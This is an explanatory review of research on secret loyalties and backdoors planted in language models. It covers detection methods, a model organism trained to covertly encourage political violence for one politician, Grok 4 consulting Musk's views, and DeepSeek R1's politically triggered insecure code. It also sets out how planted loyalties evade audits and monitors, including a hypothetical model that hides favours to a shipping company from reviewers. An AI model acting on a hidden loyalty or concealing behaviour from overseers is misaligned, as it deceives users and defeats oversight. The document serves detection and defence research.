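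In the test closest to a conditional behaviour, researchers trained models on harmful requests and answers written in a cipher. The models then gave harmful answers mainly to requests in that cipher. For each of four ciphers and two models, at least one of four SALVE runs produced an instruction that was openly harmful or mentioned harmful activity. With a control model that had never learned the cipher, SALVE produced generic instructions in all but one case. But every training example was in the cipher, so SALVE did not have to discover the condition. The researchers warn that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and that the model can invent details.

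### Identifying a hidden topic with embeddings

Jürß and Liò's method doesn't need access to any model's weights. It looks for the candidate words closest to Φ, the average difference between the embeddings of a dataset's answers and those of clean answers.

Some words come out close to almost every dataset, whatever its bias. To correct for this, the researchers subtract each word's average similarity to a set of reference datasets:

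score(w) = cos(Φ, φ(w)) − average of cos(Φ′, φ(w)) over the reference datasets

Here φ(w) is the vector of the word w, and Φ′ is the average difference for a reference dataset. When an unbiased copy of the teacher supplied the clean answers, this correction cut false identifications from 26% to 7% and raised correct ones from 90% to 97%. An identification counted as correct if a related term was among the 20 closest. The candidates were about 780 terms from Wikidata, a public database, in categories such as countries, companies and religions.

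The filters used to prepare the datasets had removed most of the words classed as related, so the method isn't just counting leftover mentions of the topic. An encoder that reads whole sentences also did better than one that averages the vectors of separate words, although the second encoder's vocabulary lacked some of the candidate terms.

A developer may not know which model wrote a dataset, or may not have a clean copy of that model. For this case, Jürß and Liò had two other models answer the same prompts and used the average of their answers as the baseline. The method identified 57% of the topics and made false identifications in 11% of cases. The drop in accuracy is understandable because Φ also contains the ordinary differences in style between the unknown teacher and the two stand-ins. With separate word vectors, the words closest to one pro-Catholic dataset were "the", "that" and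 "in". The correction for common words no longer helped, because none of the reference datasets came from the unknown teacher.

These error rates matter when a developer tests many possible principals. If the rates stay the same and one of 100 candidates is real, the developer should expect about seven false alarms with a clean copy of the teacher and eleven without one, so a long list of candidates needs a further test. Mixing in clean data also weakens the method, because Φ is an average. If only one example in 4,000 is poisoned, the bias's contribution to Φ shrinks by a factor of 4,000, while the random variation does not.

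### Reading a trait from the change in the weights

After training, a developer can examine the student model instead of the data. Amjith and colleagues developed a weight lens for students trained with LoRA. It uses the student's weight updates and the original model, but not the training data or any answers from the student.

For each candidate word w, the researchers put the word into short phrases and record the original model's activations. The difference between these and the average for the other candidates, scaled to length 1, gives a direction τ_w. They then take the updates ΔW to the matrices that add information to the model's running activations, and calculate

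s(w) = Σ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW‖²

summed over those matrices. A high score means that training has made the model write more strongly in the direction associated with the word.

The researchers used the lens to rank 12,688 English words for 30 students whose teachers had a preference for one of three animals or three colours. The right word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. The other six were near misses, with "kitten" first for students whose teachers preferred cats and "turquoise" first for one whose teacher preferred teal. When the choice was narrowed to 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. Asking the students and measuring the change in the probabilities of their answers did so for at most 17.

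For a random update, or a student trained on neutral lists, the trait's rank was no better than chance. Some word always ranks first, even for a student without a trait, so to test whether a student had one, the researchers compared its scores with those of ten neutral students and took the word that stood out most. This separated all 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones.

A variant of the lens can partly detect whether the teacher loved or hated the thing. For teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the highest-scoring words were negative ones such as "disgusting", and the thing itself usually ranked low. The researchers then scored phrases such as "love owl" and "hate owl". The "hate" phrase scored higher than the "love" phrase for 18 of 19 students, but the exact phrase ranked first among all 90 candidates for only 11. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-hating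 teachers had named cats almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers, so the weights contained information about the teacher's attitude that was missing from those answers.

In its simplest form, an update is ΔW = baᵀ, where a is the input direction that activates it and b is what it then writes. The score becomes

s(w) = ‖a‖² (τ_w · b)²

The score doesn't depend on the direction of a, which determines which inputs activate the update. In principle, the lens could therefore also detect a preference that appears only under a particular condition. Amjith and colleagues tested it only on unconditional preferences for simple concepts.

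Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare several students to find a trait without a list of candidate words. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same original model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method therefore looks for the part of the change that is most consistent:

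û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight update and S describes how the updates vary between datasets.

Suppose four datasets produce updates with trait components of 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and coding components of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average update is (1, 3), which points mostly towards coding. The variances are 0.01 and 4, and the two components are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance and gives (100, 0.75), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

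Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences, using seven new kinds of task. When they strengthened the direction STIFLE found, the model began to mention the preferred animal in answers on unrelated subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

STIFLE always finds some direction, so the developer has to check whether that direction corresponds to a trait. STIFLE can also miss a trait that differs greatly between datasets. Egan and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless, because a student wouldn't reliably acquire such a trait. That is reasonable for a general preference, but a conditional loyalty can be dangerous even if it appears in very few situations.

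### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The same kind of comparison works on planted backdoors if the auditor has both the fine-tuned model and the original. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities the two models give to possible next tokens and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Even text unrelated to the hidden behaviour can reveal the change. Other methods compare the models' activations on ordinary text, or their weights.

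*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three approaches on the same backdoored models. The planted behaviours included a fixed reply, a topic worked into ordinary answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the subject of the prompt. The best method estimated how the model's later layers would transform the main directions in the weight difference, then translated the result into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, its ten highest-ranked tokens included one that named the planted behaviour.

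Weights can reveal more than outputs or activations, and the toy model of a backdoor as a gate suggests why. The gate is nearly closed on ordinary text, so outputs and activations may change very little, but the weights that produce the behaviour are still there. Even so, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that each kind of comparison missed some backdoors designed to escape it.

They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls exposed a weakness in searching for the trigger in the weights that read a layer's input. This method often ranked the trigger first or second, but ranked it just as high in a control, which had no backdoor. It therefore detects what a model has learned to recognise, and an auditor still has to test whether the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour.

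*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also looks for triggers this way, without running the suspect model. It records how the original model represents each token at each layer, then checks which tokens produce unusually strong responses in the changed weights. Recording 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The method has to correct for directions that every fine-tuning of the same model strengthens, because otherwise they hide the trigger.

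A loyalty may depend on a subject or situation instead of a particular token. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a method for finding such conditions. The auditor trains a trusted reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for groups of prompts on which the two still differ sharply. In one case, they differed on subjects that are sensitive for China. This showed that post-training had changed how the suspect model handled those subjects, but not that anyone had intended the change. Each audit takes about as much computation as a short round of instruction tuning. The method covers only behaviours with a narrow condition, so it leaves out loyalties that activate broadly.

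An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by measuring how quickly the model learns it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's weights on examples of the behaviour. Models that already have the hidden tendency learn the behaviour in fewer steps than control models that don't. Training too many of the weights removes the difference, because the controls then learn the behaviour quickly too.

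AI agents can combine several kinds of evidence. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an agent that could read the fine-tuning data and question both models. It flagged 56.2% of its audits of harmful fine-tuned models, at a threshold set to flag 1% of its audits of harmless ones. If one model in 100 were compromised, about 36% of the flagged models would be. That is far higher than the 2.2% for individual examples, mainly because the assumed base rate is much higher. The 1% comes from audits of only five harmless models.

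### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a defender needs beforehand and in how far researchers have tested them on conditional behaviours.

| Method | What the defender needs | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The dataset and the weights of a suitable model | Mostly simple traits, plus harmful answers to requests in a cipher |
| Embeddings | The prompts and answers, clean answers for comparison, and candidate words | Simple preferences |
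| Weight lens | The original model, the student's weight update, candidate words, and neutral students for comparison | Simple preferences |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from the same teacher, and the original model | Animal preferences |
| Comparison of weights, activations or outputs | The original and fine-tuned models | Backdoors with triggers, among other behaviours |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A trusted reference model and the suspect's activations | Conditional behaviours, including ones tied to a subject |
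| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The suspect's weights and a suspicion about the behaviour | Hidden behaviours that a model may rarely show |

Provenance records can meet some of these requirements. They can identify the teacher, so that the developer can generate clean answers from an unbiased copy of it, and they can show which datasets came from the same source.

Methods that search training data for an unknown trait have hardly been tested on conditional behaviours, and questioning the model is not a reliable substitute. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questioning flagged every model with an unconditional preference as suspicious, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. Audits did much worse on models with the conditional version of the preference.

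Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original has worked better for detecting conditional behaviours, but it depends on the original being clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, the original contains the backdoor too, and the comparison may show no difference.

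## Loyalties built for study and behaviour seen in deployed models

The transfer experiments used a love of owls or a switch into French as stand-ins for a loyalty. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published models with something closer to a real loyalty: they would covertly help one politician's cause by harmful means. These are model organisms, which researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. There is much less evidence from models that companies have released to the public.

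### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty by comparison with the model before training. If c is the private condition and F an output that favours the principal, then

P_trained(F | c) > P_original(F | c)

and without c the two probabilities are about the same. The behaviour must also be harmful and concealed, and someone must have put it there before the model's release.

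In their scenario, the model encourages users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help a particular politician. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Some conversations showed the loyalty. In others the model refused because the user was not extreme or the politician was a different one.

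They tested the models on new conversations, written by a different AI model from those that had written the training data.

| Model | Acts on the loyalty when the condition holds | Behaves normally when the user is not extreme | Behaves normally for another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
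| 7 billion, without the refusals | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Size made almost no difference. The model in the last row, which was trained only on examples of the loyalty, often helped other politicians too, mostly ones politically similar to the intended principal. It seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician. Similarly, student models trained on number lists came to prefer red when their teacher preferred vermilion.

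An AI judge counted the activations. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five. In all five, the judge had wrongly reported a loyalty, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

The researchers also trained a plain backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model, which learned it far faster than the loyalty. The model learned the backdoor response before it learned to give it only when the trigger was present. Shortly after the backdoor took hold, the model also gave the response without the trigger in up to 21% of cases, and this fell to 1% only after much more training.

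Testing the models before loyalty training provides a check on the 70% figures. In a separate test, an AI agent that knew both the politician and the condition improvised 20 conversations with each model. The three loyal models acted on the loyalty in 40–50% of them. But the smallest model behaved the same way in 70% of conversations before loyalty training, probably because weak models often go along with harmful requests, whoever benefits. The trained models' refusal to give other politicians the same kind of help is better evidence of a loyalty.

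Black-box audits, in which the auditor can only talk to the model, almost never exposed the loyalty. They did only slightly better when the auditor already knew who the model was loyal to.

Of the four combinations of broad or narrow activation with broad or narrow action, these models come closest to narrow activation with narrow action. Their activation is broader than a codeword's, because they have to infer from a conversation what the user wants to do and whom it would help, but the situation is still rare and specific. Their action is more clearly narrow. They adapt their encouragement to the user's request, but their training did not teach them to look for other ways to help the politician, such as slanting a news summary.

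### Diluting the poisoned examples

About 65% of the original training set was poisoned, a share no attacker could expect to reach in a developer's own data. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-weight models on data that was mostly real conversations between users and a chatbot. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data.

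| Poisoned share | Acts on the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Each activation rate comes from 200 conversations and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so there is no clear decline. The diluted models also remained selective about the user and the politician.

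This agrees with the count rule that Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, because the researchers changed only the share of poisoned examples. Each model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, and the most diluted one saw about 1.5 million examples in total. The experiment doesn't show that a few hundred examples would be enough to plant a loyalty. Dilution may also have made the behaviour more brittle. In conversations improvised by the agent that knew what to look for, the three diluted models acted on the loyalty only 3 times in 60.

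The monitor's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell mainly because there was less poison to find. If it flags a share r of poisoned examples and a share f of clean ones, and the poisoned share is ε, then

precision = εr / (εr + (1 − ε)f)

With r = 0.4 and f = 0.02, this gives 74%, 57% and 39% for the three mixtures, close to the measured values. Both r and f are rough estimates, since the monitor flagged only 15 conversations in total.

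When poisoned conversations are even rarer, most flags are false alarms, but there can be few enough to check by hand. If 0.1% of a sample of 10,000 conversations were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 4 of the 10 poisoned ones along with 200 clean ones, and a person could read them all in a few days. Lamerton and Roger argue that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, because it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for an assistant that encourages political violence.

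The method works this well because the data was obviously poisoned. Lamerton and Roger expect that data designed to look harmless might evade a monitor entirely, but they did not try to train the loyalty with such data.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a deployed model favouring one person emerged in July 2025, just after Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4. The model searches the web and shows its reasoning before it answers. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news agency AFP saw the same behaviour when it asked whether humans should colonise Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

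In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". For another user, it instead looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom *one* should support, Grok ran broader searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

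Grok's standing instructions, which it readily repeated, told it to look for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The company said the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, then looks for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. This was apparently a stopgap, since the company also said that a fix to the model itself was "in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

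When users asked Grok for its view, Musk's opinions could shape the answer, and xAI had not told them to expect this. But a secret loyalty must also be instilled on purpose, and there is no evidence that anyone did so here. The effect of Willison's rewording supports xAI's account, since a model trained to promote Musk's opinions would probably keep doing so when the question no longer contains the word "you". However, xAI has an interest in how the behaviour is explained, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

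The deference was not well hidden either, because anyone who opened the reasoning could see the searches. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes the model as systematically consulting one individual's views before some political answers. "Systematically" seems a little strong, since the behaviour varied from one attempt to the next.

If xAI's explanation is right, the case partly resembles an inductive backdoor, because the model combined two ordinary facts, who built it and who owns the company, into a rule that nobody had written down. A model that had learned its owner's opinions in pretraining could follow the same rule without searching for them, and users would see much less evidence of it.

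### Has anyone planted a behaviour in a deployed model?

There is no publicly documented, proven case of someone planting a secret loyalty in a deployed model through its training data. There is one serious claim involving simpler hidden behaviours, but it has not been proven.

Banerjee and Aarne cite the DeepSeek R1 case as a real attack. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) inferred the poisoning from the model's behaviour, which a user could produce without an internet connection and which seemed to depend on knowledge of Pliny's work. They did not have DeepSeek's training data or a version of R1 trained without the repository. R1 could have picked up the same knowledge from other people's discussions of Pliny, or it could simply have been easy to persuade. Even on their account, the evidence shows that public text reached a model and changed what it would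 do, but not that anyone designed the behaviour in advance to serve someone.

R1 is also the clearest example of a released model that behaves worse when a prompt contains politically sensitive details. The security company CrowdStrike gave it 50 programming tasks and varied irrelevant details about who or what the code was for (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers without such details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

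The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. It rests on 250 answers, five for each task, and differs from the baseline by only a little over two standard errors if the answers are independent. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, so a few would differ this much by chance. The statistically significant effects for several subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive are stronger evidence.

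This would look much like a backdoor to a customer, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese content rules gave certain names negative associations, which affected unrelated work. The case shows how hard it is to infer intent from a model's behaviour, because an attacker could deliberately produce the same pattern and offer the same innocent explanation.

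The lack of a confirmed planting is only modestly reassuring. Leading developers keep most of their training data private, so outsiders can rarely trace a behaviour to its source. A company that found a planted behaviour might also prefer not to publish it. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty that was known to be there.

### Training on competitors' models

A hidden trait can spread between companies only if one trains on the output of another's model, which happens on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI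 secrets* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

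Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but they do not say so.

China's Ministry of Commerce defended the developers. It rejected the allegations as groundless and called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The two governments disagree about whether the practice is legitimate and how much the Chinese companies have gained from it. But they agree that developers train on each other's models, and this matters most for the spread of hidden traits.

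Sixteen million exchanges is far more data than most laboratory experiments on hidden traits have used, but other features of commercial distillation make transfer less likely. Teacher and student usually come from different model families, and customers mostly receive text instead of the teacher's full probabilities. The agencies list 18 American models as sources for Moonshot alone, so a quirk of any one of them would appear in only part of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, clean answers weakened the preferences being passed on. Much of Moonshot's data also concerns programming and mathematics, whereas the preferences in that paper passed between model families most strongly through open-ended answers.

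The student's developer can also choose which traits to keep, but it can deliberately remove only those it knows about. A White House memorandum of April 2026 warned that distillation lets foreign companies strip out safety measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the resulting data less useful. This would be a mild form of poisoning, because it would change another developer's training data without its knowledge, though the aim is to make the copied model worse rather than to plant a particular behaviour. The agencies add that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

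### What later models have visibly inherited

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures spread through OpenAI's own models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word nearly 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

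A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured creature metaphors. During reinforcement learning, these metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It attributes this to a loop in which a model picks up a habit and passes it on when its answers become training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI does not report training GPT-5.5 without the affected examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

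This is ordinary imitation, since the goblins were visible in the text and a word filter could remove them. It is still an awkward precedent, because a trait that OpenAI had rewarded in only one setting spread to others. Although nobody had tried to hide it, the company found the cause too late to keep the trait out of the next model's training.

DeepSeek R1 is again the best candidate for a hidden trait passed from one company's model to another's. CrowdStrike also tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had been trained on R1's answers. It showed largely the same political effects on code security as R1, often more strongly. Since Llama comes from Meta, an American company, distillation from R1 is a plausible source of these effects.

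To attribute this to a hidden signal, researchers would need a control student and evidence that R1's answers contained no visible trace of the trait. CrowdStrike's test had neither, and the student may simply have copied refusals, political attitudes or poor code visible in the data. Conmy filtered a Chinese model's answers before training a small Llama model on them, and the student still picked up some of the teacher's political denials. A hidden contribution is therefore possible in the commercial case, but nobody has yet demonstrated one between two commercial models.

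## Whether the three properties add up to a stronger secret loyalty

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a secret loyalty that is active in many situations and lets the model choose how to act. Concern about such broad loyalties rests on an inference from smaller findings. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites separate experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, found that these survived further training, and passed traits from one model to another. If each of these is possible, more ambitious loyalties may become possible too. Tom Davidson takes the same possibility seriously in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough. One of his open questions is whether harmless-looking data could train a model to do something as sophisticated as inserting a security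 flaw only where a reviewer would probably miss it.

### The inference step by step

Written out in full, the inference needs six premises:

1. Data that looks harmless can plant a hidden behaviour.
2. The behaviour can survive the training that follows.
3. The behaviour can pass to other models through the first model's output.
4. What holds for fixed responses and simple preferences also holds for an aim that a model pursues with its own judgment.
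5. One loyalty can have all these properties at once, in a developer's real training process.
6. The loyalty can stay hidden while the developer looks for it.

Experiments support only the claim that hidden behaviours can be planted, can survive further training and can pass to other models. Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents to plant a backdoor, but it only made the model produce gibberish. The backdoor that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted in a computer-using agent survived post-training almost intact, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested. Traits pass strongly between copies of one model, but they pass between different models mainly through ordinary text.

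There is much less evidence for the premises about judgment, combination and concealment, and the inference depends on them just as much.

### What a broad loyalty needs

Suppose a manufacturer runs its purchasing with an AI model that is secretly loyal to Halden Freight, the invented shipping company. An employee asks the model to draft the delivery requirements for a new contract. The request doesn't mention a shipping company, so the model must first recognise that Halden's interests are at stake. It must then find a way to help Halden, such as requiring deliveries through a port where Halden has the only terminal. The requirement has to look reasonable to the employee, and the model should leave it out if someone is likely to check. If the developer later trains the model on examples of fair purchasing, the loyalty has to survive that training too.

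A preference for Halden supplies none of these abilities by itself, and a fixed response replaces them with a single act chosen in advance.

A principal's interests also change. If Halden sells the terminal, the model will keep sending business to a competitor unless it is informed of the sale. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* argues that a loyal model will therefore probably need some contact with its principal, and a way to tell the principal's messages from anyone else's. The essay also describes less demanding forms of loyalty. A model might work harder, or ignore its usual limits, for anyone it takes to be the principal, or it might rate the principal too highly. Most of the traits that researchers have passed between models through unrelated data are closest to this last form.

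### Whether training has to supply the judgment

The designer of an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response, and training only has to connect them. With a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies an aim and the model works out how to pursue it. This is the main reason to think that a loyalty differs in kind from a backdoor. No set of examples can cover every situation, so the model has to generalise from them as the attacker intended. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* compares this to the alignment problem, since the attacker must also give a model one particular aim and be confident that it worked. Even the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted took far more examples than a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

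The opposing view is that capable models already have most of what a secret loyalty requires. If a user tells such a model that it secretly works for a certain government, it can draw on pretraining data about who governs that country, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave. That data contains many examples of spies, lobbyists and disloyal employees. Training might then only have to make the model adopt the role, much as training on 90 facts about Hitler made GPT-4.1 answer as him.

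There is some evidence that models can work out what would benefit a particular person without being trained to be loyal. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models how much an invented company should cut from a research or marketing budget. Each model was told to be objective and to report to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. It also saw a document showing that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to reach that target, while in others it was $30,000 short and a cut could make up the difference.

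Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. This difference could be chance (p = 0.065), but a follow-up gave a clearer result. Its four models all reported to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was another executive's. When the spending did not affect operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference.

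The effect was small and uneven. Five of the eight models clearly recommended larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, but the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, and most of the eight were old or small by the time the study appeared. A broadly loyal model would also face a far harder task, because the documents in the study named the beneficiary and stated exactly what would trigger the payment. The study therefore supports the view that models can supply some of the judgment, but it doesn't show that they would look for opportunities. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Those limitations are likely to shrink as models improve.

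A model could also know how to help Halden without being disposed to do it. The disagreement is about whether training that plants only a simple preference would also make a capable model act on it strategically. If so, a broad loyalty might need little more data than a preference does, and that data could look harmless. If not, the attacker would need many examples of loyal conduct, which someone reading the data could find. The experiments on preferences mostly tested which animal, president or religion the student models named as their favourite, so they don't settle this. A direct test would plant a preference for a company and then give the model long tasks with hidden opportunities to favour that company.

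*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* (2026) reports that training designed to widen the range of actions of one small, secretly loyal model did so, according to an AI judge's scores.

An attacker also risks planting the wrong loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who tries to make a model loyal to Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general. The essay reports little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, and cites *Phantom Transfer* and the work of Lamerton and Roger. But the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted extended to similar politicians when they left out the refusal examples, and some student models in an early report on the *Phantom Transfer* method favoured a figure related to the intended one. Precision therefore seems achievable, but it requires more data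 and more access to the training.

### The composition problem

Researchers have mostly demonstrated the three properties separately, in different models and with different behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues followed one fixed command through post-training. The student models in *Phantom Transfer* acquired a liking for Reagan or Catholicism, and those in Dubiński and colleagues' study learned to answer some prompts in French. Lamerton and Roger planted an actual loyalty, but they used openly harmful data and did not test whether the loyalty survived further training or passed to a student model.

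The properties may also work against each other. In the toy model of a backdoor as a gate, a nearly closed gate protects the behaviour from retraining but leaves a student little to copy. Suppose an always-active trait pushes a student by μ per answer on average, with random variation σ. If the gate is open only by a fraction g on ordinary text, the total push after n answers, relative to the noise, is

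(gμ/σ)√n

To keep this ratio constant, n must grow in proportion to 1/g². A gate that is one-tenth open requires 100 times as many answers as an unconditional trait, and one that is one-hundredth open requires 10,000 times as many.

A loyalty that shows more often would pass to other models more easily, but it would also give the developer more to notice and correct. This is a simplified model, and soft labels reduce the noise considerably.

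The properties can also reinforce each other. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can tie a planted behaviour more firmly to its trigger. Dilution with clean data might therefore make a conditional loyalty more selective, even though it weakens a general preference.

A condition may change when it passes to a student. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, a rare string of characters. They then trained smaller models from the same families on the teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and tested every model with the trigger and with six similar strings that should have had no effect. The table shows three of their six combinations, averaged over three runs.

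| Model family and position of the trigger | Teacher refuses: trigger | Teacher refuses: similar strings | Student refuses: trigger | Student refuses: similar strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma, random position | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
| Llama, end of the request | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |

The backdoor mostly failed to pass from teacher to student in Qwen, but it passed in a less selective form in Gemma and a far more selective form in Llama. Llama students that trained on the same prompts without a teacher learned almost the same backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples, so the data probably determined which inputs activated it. These students saw the trigger during training, unlike those in experiments on unrelated data.

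Either kind of change could make a secret loyalty useless to the attacker, because a condition that becomes too broad exposes the loyalty and one that becomes too narrow may never occur in use. An attacker who can't test the student model would not know which had happened.

### What would be left after several generations

The simplest way to estimate how a trait fades is to assume that every generation passes on the same fraction r of its strength. After n generations, the remaining share is

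rⁿ

If each generation kept 23.5% of the previous one's behaviour (r = 0.235), as in the single step measured for the French backdoor, about 5.5% of the original behaviour would remain after two generations and about 1.3% after three.

The fraction of a behaviour that passes from teacher to student varies greatly even in a single step. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a steered teacher's behaviour its student acquired, using 100 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. The student acquired 25% to 32% of the behaviour with a Llama 2 model and up to 61% with a Qwen2.5 model. If each generation passed on 61%, two generations would leave 37%.

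The fraction of a behaviour that survives each step may also vary. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each student started as a fresh copy of the original model and trained on number lists from the previous generation. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students but was still 21.1% in the tenth. If every step had kept only 55.6% of the previous rate, about 0.3% would have remained. The nine later steps kept about 90% each on average.

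Vo and colleagues point out that only the first step involved a change in the kind of data. The original teachers had trained on text about owls, while every later model trained on numbers and produced numbers. Much of the initial loss may therefore come from moving the trait into an unrelated kind of data, which later generations do not have to repeat.

This experiment's conditions favoured the trait. All the models shared the same starting weights, the lists were not mixed with other data, and the researchers had chosen two of the three starting teachers because most of their lists passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote so many words among its numbers that almost none of its lists passed, and the preference disappeared. Commercial developers change their base models and mix data from many sources, so a trait would probably fade faster in their models.

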